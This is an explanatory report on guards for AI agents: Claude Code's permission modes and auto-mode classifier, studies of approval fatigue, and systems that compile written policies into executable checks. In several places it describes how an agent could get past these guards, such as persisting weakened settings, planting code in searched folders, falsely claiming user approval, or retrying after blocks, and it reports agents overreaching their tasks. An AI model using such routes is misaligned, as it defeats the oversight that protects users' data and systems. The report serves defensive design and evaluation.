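Claude Code normally applies extra checks before the agent changes certain protected folders, including the one that holds its project settings. In the mode that bypasses permissions, it skips the prompts for these folders too. An agent could therefore weaken the settings in a session without checks, and the change would remain in a later session with checks. Anthropic says developers should use the bypass mode only in isolated environments such as containers.

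An agent may also get around a guard without changing the guard's settings. If it can write to the folders where the system looks for programs, or to files that run when a terminal opens, it can leave code there that another process later runs with broader permissions. Anthropic therefore warns against granting write access to these locations.

The remedy is to keep the configuration where the agent can't write to it. Organisations can deliver managed settings to each computer, and for simple on/off settings the managed value overrides the developer's. For lists, Claude Code combines the organisation's entries with the developer's. Administrators can lock the lists of permitted websites and of folders reopened for reading, but not the list of commands exempt from the sandbox. A developer can always add to that list, and so could an agent with write access to the developer's settings.

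Locked settings also prevent users from correcting a rule that is too strict. If the organisation has locked its list of allowed websites, a developer who needs another one has to ask an administrator to add it, and the agent can't reach the site until then.

### Missing and misconfigured guards

A guard may not be running when the agent acts. If Claude Code can't start its sandbox, for example because a required program is missing, it shows a warning and by default runs commands unsandboxed. Administrators can make Claude Code refuse to start instead. Because the sandbox doesn't support native Windows, Windows developers would then have to work in a Linux environment or a container.

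A rule can also have no effect. Claude Code accepts a rule that limits its Write tool to certain paths but never applies it, because path rules for writing must name the Edit tool. Someone who copies a path from the sandbox settings into a permission rule may protect the wrong folder, because a single leading slash means the root of the file system in sandbox settings but not in permission rules.

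Software can detect only some of these mistakes. Ray proved that if rules may use two counters that go up and down, no program can determine for every set of rules whether they could ever block anything. A program can always determine this for a more limited kind of rule that still includes spending caps and revoked access. But such a check covers only the rules, so it wouldn't reveal that the sandbox had failed to start.

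Guards can also fail in test environments. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests.

### Default denial and how users respond

The most general remedy for gaps in a list is to deny by default, which turns the whole guard into an allow list. This can block a great deal of work. When ActGov's rules came from a different benchmark, they blocked nearly everything unfamiliar.

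In everyday use, people can avoid these drawbacks by weakening the guard. For example, Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. It added that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which runs whatever program the agent writes. Anthropic therefore regards the two kinds of rule as nearly equivalent.

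Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, about 97% of rule-writers had a rule that permitted nearly anything. If they are shares of rule-writers, 48% of rule-writers had such a rule, or about 24% of all users. Very broad rules are common in either case. Anthropic says the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

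The company also reports that 62% of users had either used the bypass mode or selected "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure is harder to interpret because "don't ask again" may save a narrow rule for a single harmless command. The finding that 25% of interactive sessions began in the bypass mode is clearer. Some of those sessions may have run in containers, where Anthropic considers the mode acceptable, so the share at risk is probably lower.

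Frequent interruptions are one likely reason for these choices. Anthropic says the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because tiring approval prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks entirely. Anthropic published the usage figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that users' own rules were weak. But the figures come from actual use, which a test of a correctly configured guard cannot capture.

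Auto mode ignores the broadest allow rules, those that would let the agent run arbitrary code. Otherwise, commands allowed by these rules would never reach the classifier. The rules stay in the user's settings and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

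## Classifiers and human approval as guards

A fixed rule can detect a command that deletes a table, but it can't determine whether the user wanted the table deleted. If the user has written "clean up whatever is blocking the migration", the harness can have a person, or a second model with its own written instructions, decide whether those words cover `drop table orders`.

### Asking a person

The user who set the task may know things that aren't in any rule, such as whether a backup exists, but that knowledge helps only if the approval prompt shows what the action would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 incident reports, found that weak user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 cases users had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` names a script but does not show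 what the script will do.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much improving prompts helps. In one scenario, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what the file contains.

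Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them forbidden. They approved 55.0% of the forbidden requests when shown a conventional prompt, and 24.2% when shown a display that quoted the user's restriction and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps. When shown a plain log of the same facts, they approved 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from showing the facts, and the difference between the log and the display could be chance. Compared with the conventional prompt, the display also reduced approval of harmless requests from 91.7% to 85.8% and raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds, which would add about 28 minutes a day at a hundred prompts.

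Few people will spend that long on prompts. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to prompts after seeing many of them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the commands are probably harmless, but users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. In a user study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure rather than growing trust.

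Reducing the number of prompts does not necessarily improve the decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. The three groups worked under different systems:

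| Who decided | Average prompts | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the participant | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The participant's own rules, set in advance | 10.9 | about 40% |

The screening model referred all seven cases of overreach to the participants, so every miss in that group was a human decision. In the third group, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Yan recruited part of this group separately, so its lower figure is less certain. Some of these approvals were not mistakes. Most participants approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, for example, and a person who approves such a call after reading a clear description has authorised it.

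An 18-action session is probably too short to show much fatigue. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated longer-term effects by assuming that each prompt makes the next approval more likely. In the simulation, fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones covered the actions that mattered.

### A classifier has its own written policy

A classifier guard combines an external guard with a written policy. Like a hook, it runs outside the agent and can refuse a call. But it is also a language model following rules written in prose, so it can misread a rule or apply it to the wrong case.

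In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic supplies rules, and users can add their own in ordinary sentences. "Hard deny" rules, such as the built-in one against sending confidential data outside, apply whatever the user says. A listed exception or a request for the exact action can override "soft deny" rules, such as the one against force-pushing (overwriting the history of a shared repository). For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force push, but "clean up the repo" does not. Auto mode combines exceptions from different sources, so a developer's exception can override the organisation's soft deny rule.

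The classifier also reads the project's CLAUDE.md, so a line there about production data affects both the agent and the classifier. If the user types "don't push" during the session, the classifier treats that as a reason to block pushes. However, it looks for the instruction in the conversation each time, and Anthropic's *Permission modes* warns that summarizing the conversation can remove it. The classifier could therefore fail in the way Yue suspected her email agent had. Anthropic recommends a deny rule when the user needs a guarantee.

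### How auto mode decides

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, dates the launch to 24 March 2026. Suppose that an agent in auto mode proposes to drop the `orders` table on the production server. The harness and classifier then proceed as follows:

1. The harness applies its fixed permission rules, which settle some calls outright.
2. If no rule settles the matter, the harness allows actions that only read and most file edits inside the project. Anthropic exempts these edits because users can review them through version control.
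3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including this database command. A fast filter gives a one-word verdict under an instruction to err towards blocking. If it does not flag the call, the call runs.
4. If it does, the classifier examines the same material again, this time reasoning before it answers. The second verdict replaces the first.
5. If the second verdict is also to block, the harness drops the call and gives the agent the reason. It also tells the agent to find a safer approach and not to work around the block.
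6. After 3 consecutive blocks or 20 in total, the harness goes back to asking the user.

The two stages save time and money because most calls pass the filter and need no reasoning. The limits on repeated blocks matter because the classifier could miss any further forbidden attempt. With a 17% miss rate, at least one of ten independent forbidden attempts would get through about 84% of the time.

Repeated blocks can also mean that the classifier is wrong. According to Anthropic, this usually happens because the classifier lacks information about the company's servers and services, and it may then keep refusing the same harmless step.

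Unattended runs have no user to take over. In the March version, the process ended when such a run reached either limit. Under the current documentation, the harness blocks the action and lets the agent continue, so reaching a limit no longer prevents further attempts. The harness also blocks the action if the classifier returns no verdict. The default classifier model has changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, so error rates from March may not apply to the current version.

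### What the classifier does not see

In the design Anthropic described in March, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. Otherwise, an agent trying to drop the table could write that the user had already agreed, and the classifier might accept the claim. In Ray's experiment, a short false claim of approval sharply raised the miss rates of most judges, which suggests that the danger is real. The harness also withholds tool results, because a web page or file might contain planted instructions addressed to the classifier.

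This leaves the classifier with less evidence. If an agent deletes job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent got the identifier from a database query or made it up. Anthropic tried including the agent's text and the tool results, but the classifier then did worse on real cases of overreach. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly requested.

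Delegation needs extra checks for a similar reason. When one agent hands work to another, the first agent's instructions replace the user's messages, so everything it asks for would look authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the handover, while it can still compare it with what the user said. It reviews the second agent's actions again before the results come back, in case planted text redirected that agent.

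### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic's results from March show the effect of adding the reasoning stage:

| | Filter alone | Filter and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks, 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

On the real tool calls, the reasoning stage reduced false blocks from about 850 to 40. This affects safety as well as convenience, because *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) notes that users frustrated by false denials may disable a guard or grant wider permissions. But the reasoning stage can only release calls that the filter has flagged, so it cannot reduce the number of misses and may increase it.

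The size of the increase on real overreach is very uncertain. Of the 52 cases, 17% is about nine and 6.6% is between three and four, so the increase comes from five or six cases. The sample also contains no overreach that everyone overlooked, because the cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later.

The classifier's misses usually came from wrongly inferring that the user had consented. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) as permission for a force push. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The current rules require the user to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force push would overwrite.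 The classifier still has to judge whether a message names both.

A harder test gave much worse results. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests in which the goal was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk was not. Agents responded with 253 actions that changed something, and 36.8% of these were file edits inside the project, which the classifier doesn't check. When a command-line tool was missing, for instance, agents tended to edit the underlying files directly. Auto mode as a whole missed 81.0% of the forbidden actions. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did examine, its miss rate was 70.3% and its false block rate 31.9%. Ji and colleagues chose ambiguous requests on purpose, so these figures don't contradict those from March. They suggest that the classifier is least reliable when the request doesn't make clear what is permitted.

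### Testers compared with the classifier

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison with human reviewers. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

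The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). From these totals and the overlap that Anthropic reports, the full comparison follows:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is hardly better than the classifier alone. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomly assigned the planted command's position, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for example by clicking faster.

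The study has other limits. Anthropic commissioned it and had an interest in the result. The testers worked in an artificial codebase, where destroying a database would have had no consequences for them, and a developer might take more care with a company's live records. Each session had only one planted command, so the study provides little evidence of how people react after catching a first dangerous request. It also compares only how many dangerous commands each side stopped, not how much harmless work each held up.

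People did much better in the studies by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues, blocking 59.6% and 45.0% of forbidden actions with ordinary approval prompts. Forbidden actions made up 7 of 18 requests in Yan's study and half of the requests in Hossain's, so participants had good reason to stay alert. The participants and prompt wording also differed between studies, so the rarity of forbidden actions may not explain the whole gap. Developers' everyday work is probably closer to the August study in this respect, because dangerous commands are rare in both.

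Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode, a model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

Outside testers helped improve the classifier somewhat. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which gave the classifier more information about the repository and stricter rules on data. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

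Even so, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In the running example, an ask rule for commands on the production server would prompt the user for this review. If the agent seldom touched that server, the prompts would be rare, and the person answering them would have more reason to read each one.

### A probability threshold with executable checks

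Auto mode's classifier returns a verdict, whereas JevAct, which *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents as a "decision gate", uses a model that returns a probability. JevAct's developers can therefore set the confidence required before the gate acts. Before deployment, a language model converts a company's policy into yes/no questions and short programs. The programs check facts in the records, such as whether a customer booked a flight less than 24 hours ago. A smaller model, Kev, answers questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed the cancellation.

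For each question, Kev gives the probability that the answer is yes, P(yes). The gate counts the answer as no only if P(yes) ≤ 0.05. The gate flags the proposed action if a program finds a violation or the answers fail the company's rule. It then sends the agent an explanation so that the agent can revise the proposal.

The strict threshold produces few false blocks but many misses. On 260 proposed changes to airline bookings that people or tests had labelled correct or incorrect, Kev's questions caught 32 of the 101 incorrect changes (a 68% miss rate) and flagged 2 of the 159 correct ones (a 1.3% false block rate). A good threshold for one model may be poor for another. With a smaller version of Kev and shorter inputs, raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.10 increased the catches from 8 to 16 of 69 without adding a false block.

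In a test on 50 airline tasks with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the programs helped more than the model's answers. The agent completed 50.0% of the tasks without the gate, 57.1% with the model's answers alone, 68.0% with the programs alone and 72.0% with both. Each figure comes from a single run, and the last two differ by only two tasks. Making GPT-4.1 reconsider every change once, without checking it, brought no improvement. For another agent, gpt-oss-120b, a similar recheck helped as much as the full gate, so that agent's gains may have come from the chance to reconsider rather than from the gate's verdicts.

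JevAct also misses some errors at any threshold. Of the 101 incorrect changes, 42 passed every question, because the questions covered the company's policy but not everything the customer had asked for. In addition, after the gate has flagged two proposals, the third runs without a check. This prevents a mistaken gate from blocking a booking indefinitely, but it would be unsafe for a guard on production data, since an agent that kept trying to drop a table would succeed on its third attempt.

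## Turning written rules into executable checks

JevAct still queries a model when the agent proposes an action. A company can instead have a model translate its written policy into executable checks before deployment, so that ordinary programs make most or all of the later decisions. Few written rules are currently enforced by such programs. According to *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), only about 4 to 16% of the security rules that developers write in CLAUDE.md match a built-in control, depending on how strictly a match is defined. Neither the file nor the agent shows which rules match.

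### The translation procedure

Suppose a rules file contains the line "never delete data without approval" under the headings "Database" and "Production". Translating it takes roughly five steps:

1. Extract the rule with its context. Without its headings, the line would also forbid deletions on the test server. The translator therefore rewrites it as a sentence that can stand alone, such as "on the production database, never delete data without approval".
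2. Decide what evidence would show a violation, and whether the guard can see it before the action. Here the evidence is the server's address, the database statement and a record of approvals.
3. Generate a check, including a condition for when it applies.
4. Test the check on actions whose correct answer is known.
5. Run it on every action, and give the agent the reason for any refusal.

The condition in step 3 is easy to get wrong. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) describes a benchmark that converts 823 mandatory repository rules into programs for grading agents' work. Each program first looks for code that the rule covers and returns "inapplicable" if it finds none, so an agent gets no credit for a rule that didn't apply. If the condition is too narrow, the program misses violations.

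Some rules never become checks. *TellOnce* (2026) presents a system that learns lasting rules from users' corrections. The system generates three to nine test cases for each check, including cases where the rule doesn't apply. If it can't validate a check, it keeps the rule as guidance for the agent. It does not simplify a rule just to make it checkable. Voria and colleagues could turn 62.9% of their instructions into measurement scripts, but only 48.5% of those about security.

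### One rule through ContextCov

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) applies this procedure to rules files. One example comes from Microsoft's rules file for agents working on its code editor, VS Code. The file forbids compiling the project with `npm run compile`, because a background task already compiles the code whenever it changes.

ContextCov extracts the line together with its heading, "Validating TypeScript changes". A language model rewrites it as "Block npm run compile commands" and classifies it as a process rule, meaning one about which commands to run. Claude Code then writes a short Python function and revises it after trying it on sample cases. In simplified form, the function is:

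```
check(command, arguments):
    if command is "npm" and arguments are "run compile":
        DENY, "Check the build task's output instead."
    otherwise: ALLOW
```

A program confirms that the function has valid syntax and runs without crashing. ContextCov saves the function next to the original sentence, where a developer can read, edit or disable it.

To enforce the rule, ContextCov places a stand-in program called `npm` in a folder that the shell searches first. When the agent runs `npm`, the stand-in calls the check, then either blocks the command with an explanation or passes it to the real program.

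Rules about source code and architecture need different evidence, so ContextCov checks them differently:

| Kind of rule | Example from VS Code | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Do not run `npm run compile` | Inspect the command before it runs |
| Source code | Omit unnecessary parentheses around a function's parameter | Parse the code and search its structure |
| Architecture, visible in the structure | Put files under `workbench` in one of four subfolders | Check file locations and which modules import which |
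| Architecture, dependent on purpose | Do not use another component's storage keys | Ask a model, which can only warn |

Only the process checks are guards in the strict sense, because they can stop a command. The others examine code the agent has already written and report problems for it to fix. Sharma intends the whole system to catch mistakes by well-meaning agents, not to serve as a security boundary.

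### What the 88.3% measures

Sharma tested ContextCov on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent was GPT-5.2 running in the OpenCode harness. The share of its final changes with no violations rose from 67.0% with the rules only in the prompt to 88.3% when ContextCov also gave feedback. The violations that remained with ContextCov were all of source-code rules.

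The comparison favours ContextCov because the same checks produced the feedback and the score. The agent using ContextCov had up to five rounds to correct its work, while the prompt-only agent got no feedback before its work was scored. The result is useful evidence that agents can satisfy a check when it reports their errors, but it doesn't show that they followed the rules as intended. People reviewed 384 violations that the checks had found in existing code and judged 82.8% of them genuine. Sharma doesn't report what share of violations the checks missed.

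The rules may also have been unusually easy to turn into checks. A language model wrote the rules files from contributor guides, automated test settings and the configuration of existing code-checking tools, and the last two are already precise enough for a program to follow.

A third group of runs used a model as a critic in place of the checks, and only 50.3% of its final changes were free of violations. That figure is doubtful because the paper reports the same results for these changes, 151 clean and an average of 1.01 violations, under both the executable checks and the critic's own review. One set of numbers may have been copied from the other.

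ContextCov did not seem to make the agent worse at resolving issues. The agent resolved 57.3% of them with ContextCov and 53.0% without it. The difference is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.031) but would not be after a standard correction for the study's three comparisons. The average task took 422 seconds with ContextCov and 328 without it.

### NOMOS: verifying the rules before deployment

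*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) restricts the translating model to filling in a form instead of writing code. The form contains a condition, the tools that the rule covers and the policy sentence behind it. The conditions come from a fixed list that people prepared in advance, along with a program to evaluate each one. For example, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a ban on the tool for changing flights whenever the condition "cabin is basic economy" holds.

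The compiler works in four passes:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause. It does this five times, and the compiler later drops rules that too few of the runs produced.
3. A program checks whether each proposed rule could work, and repairs or rejects those that could not.
4. A program writes out the surviving rules with their source sentences.

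The third pass needs only the proposed rule, the list of tools and their arguments, and two tables about the conditions. It found structural defects in 29 of 79 proposed rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a shop. One shop rule blocked all tools, including the two that authenticate customers, until the agent had authenticated the customer, so no conversation could have got past it. The compiler removed those two tools from the rule. Other proposed rules required the customer's approval to look up a flight's status, or depended on an argument that the tool does not accept.

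In a separate test with every check in this pass switched off, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could not function.

A rule can also be well formed but wrong. A telecoms policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a ban on sending requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. NOMOS finds such errors by replaying the rules over recorded sessions of an unguarded agent. In sessions that ended successfully, the reversed rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests (96%), above the 90% at which NOMOS flags a rule for repair.

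Once deployed, the gate uses only facts from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't unlock an action by claiming that the user approved it. Each decision takes a few microseconds and does not involve a model.

Yu and colleagues tested the gate in simulated customer service with the model gemma-4-26B as the agent. They scored the calls that changed a record against separate, hand-written rules:

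| | Violations without gate | Violations with gate | Tasks completed without gate | Tasks completed with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% | 2.6% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Shop | 30.8% | 6.9% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The airline agent made 116 changes with the gate and 353 without it, so part of its safety came from acting less. Neither difference in completed tasks is statistically significant for a single attempt, but the guarded airline agent was significantly more likely to succeed on every attempt when a task was run two, three or four times. The company behind NOMOS has not released the compiler or the programs that evaluate the conditions, so outsiders can read the rules but cannot fully check how the gate applies them.

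### Guards validated by tests

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM Research system that has a model write policy checks as ordinary code and then tests them. The system first lists the rules that apply to each tool, with the supporting sentences and examples of obeying and breaking each rule. A model turns the examples into tests and writes a guard for each tool. If a test fails, the model revises the guard until all tests pass or it runs out of attempts.

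Guards that passed these tests could still be wrong. The researchers wrote 61 further tests by hand, and guards from the best model, GPT-4.1, had an average pass rate across tools of 82% when people had matched the rules to the tools and 75% when a model had. The pass rate for the worst tool was 54%. Matching by a model also introduced errors, since the best model found only 77% of the relevant policy passages. Its overall accuracy score fell from 0.80 to 0.65 when the researchers appended rules from an unrelated business.

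Even these imperfect guards raised the agent's success rate from 45.0% to 68.5% on 22 airline tasks in which the customer asked for something against policy. The share of tasks in which it succeeded in all ten attempts rose from 22.7% to 50.0%. These figures can't be compared with those for NOMOS because the agents, tasks and scoring differed.

Sources disagree about whether the generated guards have access to the conversation. Zwerdling and colleagues list it among a guard's inputs, and a guard would need it to check that a customer had confirmed a cancellation. But *PolicyGuard* (2026), which compares their system with its own model-based guard, reports that the generated guards have no access to the chat history. If that is true of the public code, those guards cannot enforce rules about what the customer said.

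The three systems establish different things before a check goes live:

| System | What the validation establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCov | The generated code is valid and runs | Whether it captures the rule, apart from the sample cases the model tried |
| Zwerdling and colleagues | The guard gives the expected answers on the generated tests, if it passes them all | Cases without a test, and tests that share the guard's misreading |
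| NOMOS | Each rule names real tools, can evaluate its condition and does not block its own release | Whether the condition means what the sentence means, and whether two rules block each other |

None of them proves that the check matches the policy. VeriGuard, as Yu and colleagues describe it, offers a stronger guarantee by proving that the generated code meets a formal contract. But the contract is also translated from the written policy, and the proof does not show that this translation is accurate.

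### Where translation fails

Some rules are too vague to determine what the check should do. Sharma's example is "Use pnpm", which refers to a program that installs packages. ContextCov applies the rule strictly and blocks three rival programs everywhere in the project. The rule's writer may have meant only the `backend` folder and left this unstated because colleagues would know it. Sharma accepts such false blocks because they prompt the writer to clarify the rule. That works if someone is available to correct the file, but an unattended agent may get stuck.

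A program cannot observe intent, so translating a rule about intent into code requires choosing a substitute that it can observe. Yu and colleagues wrote a banking policy that forbids changes the account holder did not ask for. Their gate counts a payment as requested if the user named the recipient or had dealt with that recipient before. In AgentDojo's banking attacks, no payment reached the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 runs the agent followed a planted instruction to pay someone in the user's transaction history. In a messaging test, a similar check required the user to have named the target. It stopped every attack, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed in runs without an attack from 90.5% to 14.3%, because agents there often have to act on names and links they find while reading.

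In other cases the deciding fact is not available before the action. Zwerdling and colleagues have a model review each rule and set aside those that a guard could not check from the call, the conversation or a lookup. Like other guards, theirs also miss cases where the agent fails to take a required action. A translator may keep only the checkable part of a rule. The airline's policy, for example, requires the agent to list the details of a change and then get a "yes". For scoring, Yu and colleagues used hand-written rules that test for the "yes" but not the list, which they considered impossible for a program to check.

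The hardest error to notice is a misreading of the policy that the check enforces perfectly. The airline's policy bans modifying basic economy flights, but elsewhere it lets customers change cabin if they keep the same flights. The compiled rule blocked these cabin changes too. Yu and colleagues missed the error when they compared the refusals with their hand-written rules, which contained the same misreading and agreed with all 228 refusals in the airline test. They found it only when they compared individual refusals with the policy and the records.

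A translator can also skip a rule. NOMOS extracted rules from 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections and 8 of the shop policy's 12. Of the 40 violations that remained in the shop test, 21 involved two clauses that NOMOS had never turned into rules. An agent may still follow a skipped rule if the rule remains in the prompt, but nothing warns a developer who assumes that the gate covers the whole policy.

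### One rule, two defensible checks

The airline's confirmation rule shows how much can depend on a choice that the policy's author never made. It requires "explicit user confirmation" before any actions that update the booking database. Suppose a customer wants to change a flight and add a bag. The agent lists both changes, the customer answers "yes", and the agent makes two calls. Two reasonable checks disagree about the second:

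```
per_action(call):
    if the user has said "yes" since the last change: ALLOW
    otherwise: DENY

per_batch(call):
    if the user said "yes" to a list that includes this call: ALLOW
    otherwise: DENY
```

The first allows the flight change but blocks the bag change until the customer confirms again. The second allows both. The first may be better because the result of one change may affect whether the customer still wants the next, but the second has support too, since the customer saw both changes and agreed to them.

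NOMOS enforces the first reading. In one session, a customer confirmed a booking and the call failed because of a formatting error. The gate blocked the agent's second attempt, and the agent passed the customer to a human. Yu and colleagues defend this by arguing that an agent retrying by itself can drift away from what the user approved, but here the agent was retrying the same booking the customer had already confirmed.

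The choice of reading also changes the measured results. Of the changes the unguarded airline agent made, 66.3% broke the rules under the first reading and 36.8% under the second. For the shop, the share of sessions that completed the task without a violation rose with the gate from 41.0% to 47.8% under the first reading. Under the second, it rose from 47.1% to 47.8%, which could easily be chance.

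Better testing can't show which check is right, because each would pass tests based on the interpretation it implements. The policy's owner has to choose an interpretation and write it into the policy. For the rule about production data, adding one sentence would be enough: "One approval may cover several deletions if it names each of them."

### Keeping prose and checks together

When a rule exists as both prose and code, someone can edit one and forget the other. If a team relaxes only the prose, the old check still blocks actions that are now permitted. If the team tightens only the prose, the check allows actions that the new rule forbids, and people who read the policy may think the stricter rule is being enforced.

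Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* documents a component for agent workflows that is based on the IBM system. The component's "Generate" setting produces new guard code from the policy, while "Guard" reuses code generated earlier. A user who edits the policy should therefore run "Generate" again rather than assume the stored code has changed.

ContextCov gives each rule an identifier computed only from the rule's text and headings. Editing the rule changes the identifier, so the system can regenerate that rule's check and keep the others. But the identifier stays the same if a developer edits the stored check by hand, or if the company moves its production data to a server that the check does not cover.

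NOMOS repeats most of its structural checks whenever it loads a rules file, so it also checks files that people have edited. In one case, the repeated checks removed a rule that would have blocked all 14 airline tools. But a well-formed rule from last year's policy would still pass. Because each NOMOS rule includes the policy sentence it came from, a team could write a simple program to flag any rule whose sentence is no longer in the policy.

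Sharma recommends testing changes to a rules file the way developers test code changes, by running the new checks on the existing project before accepting the edit. He also suggests that an agent blocked by a badly worded rule could propose a correction. A person should approve the correction, since the agent would otherwise be changing its own guard.

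## Experiments that compare policies with guards

In Sharma's test of ContextCov, every agent had the written rules, and the same checks provided both the feedback and the scores. Three experiments from October and November 2026 compare written policies with guards in other ways, but each lacks something a full comparison would need.

### A policy in the prompt or in a trained guard

Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) at Amazon Web Services (AWS) asked in *AgentPolicyForge* whether an agent obeys a policy in its prompt well enough or needs a second model to check its calls. They built a benchmark, PolicyGym, from simulated business applications with resettable databases. They created its policies from ten templates, including a cap on transfer size, a ban on certain operations at night and a rule that users may change only their own records.

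A tool call can break such a policy in three ways. The tool may be forbidden, the call may access a forbidden record or table, or an argument may fail a condition such as a spending limit. Every violation in PolicyGym uses an allowed tool. Otherwise, a guard could score well just by comparing the tool's name with a list. Under the rule "Each transfer must not exceed $500", transfers of $400 and $600 use the same tool, so the guard has to read the amount.

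The researchers produced the test cases in four steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the policy and wrote a user's request, aimed either at a violation or at a permitted action.
2. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as the agent, received the request but not the policy, and proposed tool calls.
3. The researchers ran the calls and recorded the outcome.
4. A program and a language model each judged whether a call had broken the policy, and a person checked the model's verdict. The researchers discarded any case that the program could not decide or that failed the person's check.

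The main test has 535 episodes with a violation and 535 without. The guard is Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, trained for ten rounds. In each round, the attacking model wrote new requests using a growing collection of strategies, and the guard trained on roughly 150 labelled calls, including some it had just misjudged. The table also includes guards without this training.

| Control | Episodes in which a violation ran | Permitted episodes refused |
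|---|---|---|
| None | 98.50% | 0.00% |
| Policy in the agent's prompt | 14.77% | 8.79% |
| Qwen3-14B as guard, trained | 8.22% | 7.48% |
| Qwen3-14B as guard, before training | 19.63% | 3.55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as guard | 10.47% | 5.23% |
| Clef-Flash as guard | 13.46% | 12.15% |
| Phi-4 as guard | 14.95% | 28.41% |
| GPT-6-luna as guard | 16.64% | 15.14% |
| PolicyGuard-4B as guard | 32.52% | 2.80% |

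The 98.50% violation rate is almost entirely a result of how the researchers chose the cases. They included an episode in this half of the test only if the agent had already made a forbidden call without knowing the policy, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents break rules in ordinary use. The drop to 14.77% is informative, though, because it shows that telling the agent the policy prevented about 85% of the violations.

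The trained guard did better still, with violations in 44 episodes compared with 79 for the agent that had the policy. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference in refusals, 40 episodes compared with 47, could easily be.

Moving the policy from the agent to a guard is not enough by itself to improve results. In the main test, Haiku, with no special training, missed fewer violations and refused fewer permitted requests than the prompted agent. Phi-4 missed about as many violations as the prompted agent and refused three times as many permitted requests. PolicyGuard-4B, a model that other researchers had trained to check web agents against policies, missed more than twice as many violations as the prompted agent.

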